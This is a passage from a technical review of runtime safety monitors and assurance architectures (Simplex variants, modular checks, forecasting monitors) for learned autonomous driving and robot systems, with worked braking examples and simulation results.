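Kim and colleagues describe a similar problem in robots with several safety checks. If each check applies its own strictest rule, the robot may reject good plans or stop for no reason. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. They suggest that the plan check should approve the movement if the motion check can keep a wide enough clearance, such as 1 m instead of the usual 0.3 m. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but they illustrate it with an imagined case, not an experiment.

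### When modules exchange learned features

A contract for the braking car can limit the distance error because distance has a true value. Many end-to-end systems also pass learned features between their parts. These features are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. A contract cannot require feature 37 to be within 0.2 of its correct value, because it has no correct value. Engineers could rotate all the features and reverse the rotation in the next layer without changing how the car drives, but any limits on individual features would no longer apply.

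Some end-to-end systems also produce an object list, which has a meaning, unlike the learned features. But if the planner also receives those features, a contract on the list covers only part of its input. The planner could then rely on the features and keep driving even though the list includes the stalled vehicle.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that information and uncertainty can be lost at every boundary between modules. As a research agenda, the paper proposes building explicit interfaces around the learned modules. A module that reports a pedestrian should also report the pedestrian's position, the time for which the report is valid, the uncertainty, and the conditions under which the report is reliable. If those conditions fail, the module should return "unknown".

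That loss is the main argument for end-to-end training. Guan and colleagues point out that planners in modular stacks may work from delayed or simplified descriptions that omit details from the original sensor data. Joint training lets the system learn what its later parts need. Engineers can still put a runtime safety envelope around an end-to-end system, as a separate layer that checks each planned motion against a few safety limits and overrides it if necessary. The envelope uses the plan, which is in metres and seconds, and its own measurements of obstacles, so it doesn't need contracts for the learned features.

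Kim and colleagues (February 2026) argue that neither safety training inside the model nor a single external check is enough. Training data contain few catastrophic failures, and a well-trained model can still fail in unfamiliar conditions with nothing to stop the resulting action. A check on motion can prevent collisions but can't detect an inappropriate plan. They therefore propose separate monitors for perception, plans and control, along with two gates the robot can't bypass. One rejects unsuitable plans, and the other changes or blocks unsafe movements.

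The disagreement depends partly on which hazards matter. Ullrich and colleagues compare a congested motorway with a street near a school that has just let out, where children may step out from between parked vehicles. The free space looks much the same in both, so an envelope that checks only for visible obstacles would permit the same speed, although the car should slow down near the school.

A check on the final motion is enough for the stalled vehicle if the envelope can reliably detect it, but the school requires something that can interpret the scene. The available interpreters are also learned, so they may make the same mistakes as the driving model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a large model may also respond too slowly. Modular checks can therefore cover more hazards than an envelope can, but there is no proof that they will catch the additional ones. The paper makes a good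 case that each existing type of check leaves gaps, but it doesn't show by experiment that the proposed combination closes them.

### What a runtime safety layer can prove

Runtime assurance pairs a complex component that engineers can't verify with a simple one they can. The simple component monitors the complex one and takes over when necessary. Bansal and colleagues trace the idea to Lui Sha's Simplex architecture for control systems.

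An earlier design, Perception Simplex, applies it to obstacle detection. If the learned detector misses an obstacle that the geometric lidar detector finds, the safety layer stops the car. The guarantee holds only below a maximum speed, which depends on the obstacle's height. Suppose k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 m. The lidar detector is then guaranteed to find a stalled car 1.5 m tall at up to 60 m, but a crate 0.5 m tall only at up to 10 m. Ignoring the time between lidar scans, the moving car is guaranteed to stop in time for the stalled car from speeds up to about 22 m/s, but for the crate only from speeds up to about 8 m/s.

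Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex, published in 2026, reduces this problem by letting the learned system and the safety layer exchange information:

- **From the safety layer to the planner:** before overriding a plan, the safety layer sends the planner the constraint it violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise the car brakes.
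- **From the learned system to the safety layer:** the safety layer uses the learned lane boundaries to locate each obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety constraints, given a reliable check and a set of states in which braking keeps the car safe. But they assume only that braking keeps the car inside this set, and an accepted learned action could take it outside. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 51 m from a stalled vehicle, can hold its speed for one more frame without hitting anything, but it is then 49 m away and can no longer stop in time. To complete the proof by induction, the check must also test whether the car could still stop from the next state, as Clement and colleagues' monitor does.

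They also prove that a fault in the learned obstacle detector alone can't make the car unsafe, as long as lane detection is correct. The safety layer may not use the output of any module that feeds into the obstacle detector, since a fault in that module could disable both. The model of how faults spread has no feedback loops, so it doesn't cover the circular stacks that Ullrich and colleagues describe. The guarantee also requires working sensors, and it covers only stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away from the car.

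Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on learned lane detection doesn't weaken the formal guarantee, because a car with faulty lane detection is already outside the guarantee of Perception Simplex. They acknowledge that it raises the risk when both learned detectors are faulty, and describe this as a deliberate trade-off. In that case, let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault reaches the planner, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault reaches the safety layer. The failure probabilities are

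- learned system alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If all three values are 0.5, these come to 75%, 50% and 62.5%. The braking car example shows why Synergistic Simplex is worse here than its predecessor, Perception Simplex. If lane detection wrongly places the stalled vehicle in the next lane, Perception Simplex still brakes, but Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle.

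In return, the car gets stuck less often. Bansal and colleagues tested each design in CARLA ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one in a neighbouring lane. They made the learned system, an end-to-end driving model called TransFuser++, miss the obstacle every time.

| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
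| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The difference between one and seven completed routes is unlikely to be chance. These tests used only the lane information, because TransFuser++ can't accept external constraints. In a separate test of replanning in the nuPlan simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one stack.

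The safety layer leaves most of the driving to the learned system, including steering, following traffic rules and responding to crossing vehicles and pedestrians. It can guarantee that the car stops for a stalled lorry, but not that the car gives way to a cyclist.

### Forecasting a safety violation

A monitor can cover more kinds of failure if engineers accept measured accuracy instead of a proof. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, train a neural network to forecast a safety margin over the next 3 s. The forecaster uses the learned module's recent outputs, recent values of the margin, and conditions such as cloud and the angle of the sun. It doesn't need access to the module's internals, so it could monitor a network bought from another company.

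The forecast is a range of possible values, so a cautious monitor can raise an alarm whenever the 99.5th percentile, close to the worst value in the range, would violate the requirement. Sharifi and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxiing aircraft with two safety requirements. For the requirement to stay near the centre line, the best network missed about 17 of roughly 49,000 violations, and 92% of its alarms were correct. For the other requirement, it caught 93% of violations, but about seven in ten alarms were false. Basing alarms for that requirement on the middle of the range instead made 80% of them correct but caught only 62% of violations.

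These figures apply to the simulated test conditions and don't bound the miss rate on a new runway. The forecasting network can also fail when conditions change, so the monitor, like the module it checks, relies on the assumption that its data match deployment conditions.

For the braking car, a 3 s forecast could warn of a collision from 60 m away, five frames before the last safe moment to brake. But the monitor needs recent values of the margin, which here is the gap to the stalled vehicle. The aircraft can get its distance from the centre line from satellite positioning, but the car has no such measurement for a vehicle that perception has missed. The lidar detector from Perception Simplex could measure the gap. The car would then already have a guaranteed detection, so the forecast would mainly help it slow down earlier and more gently.
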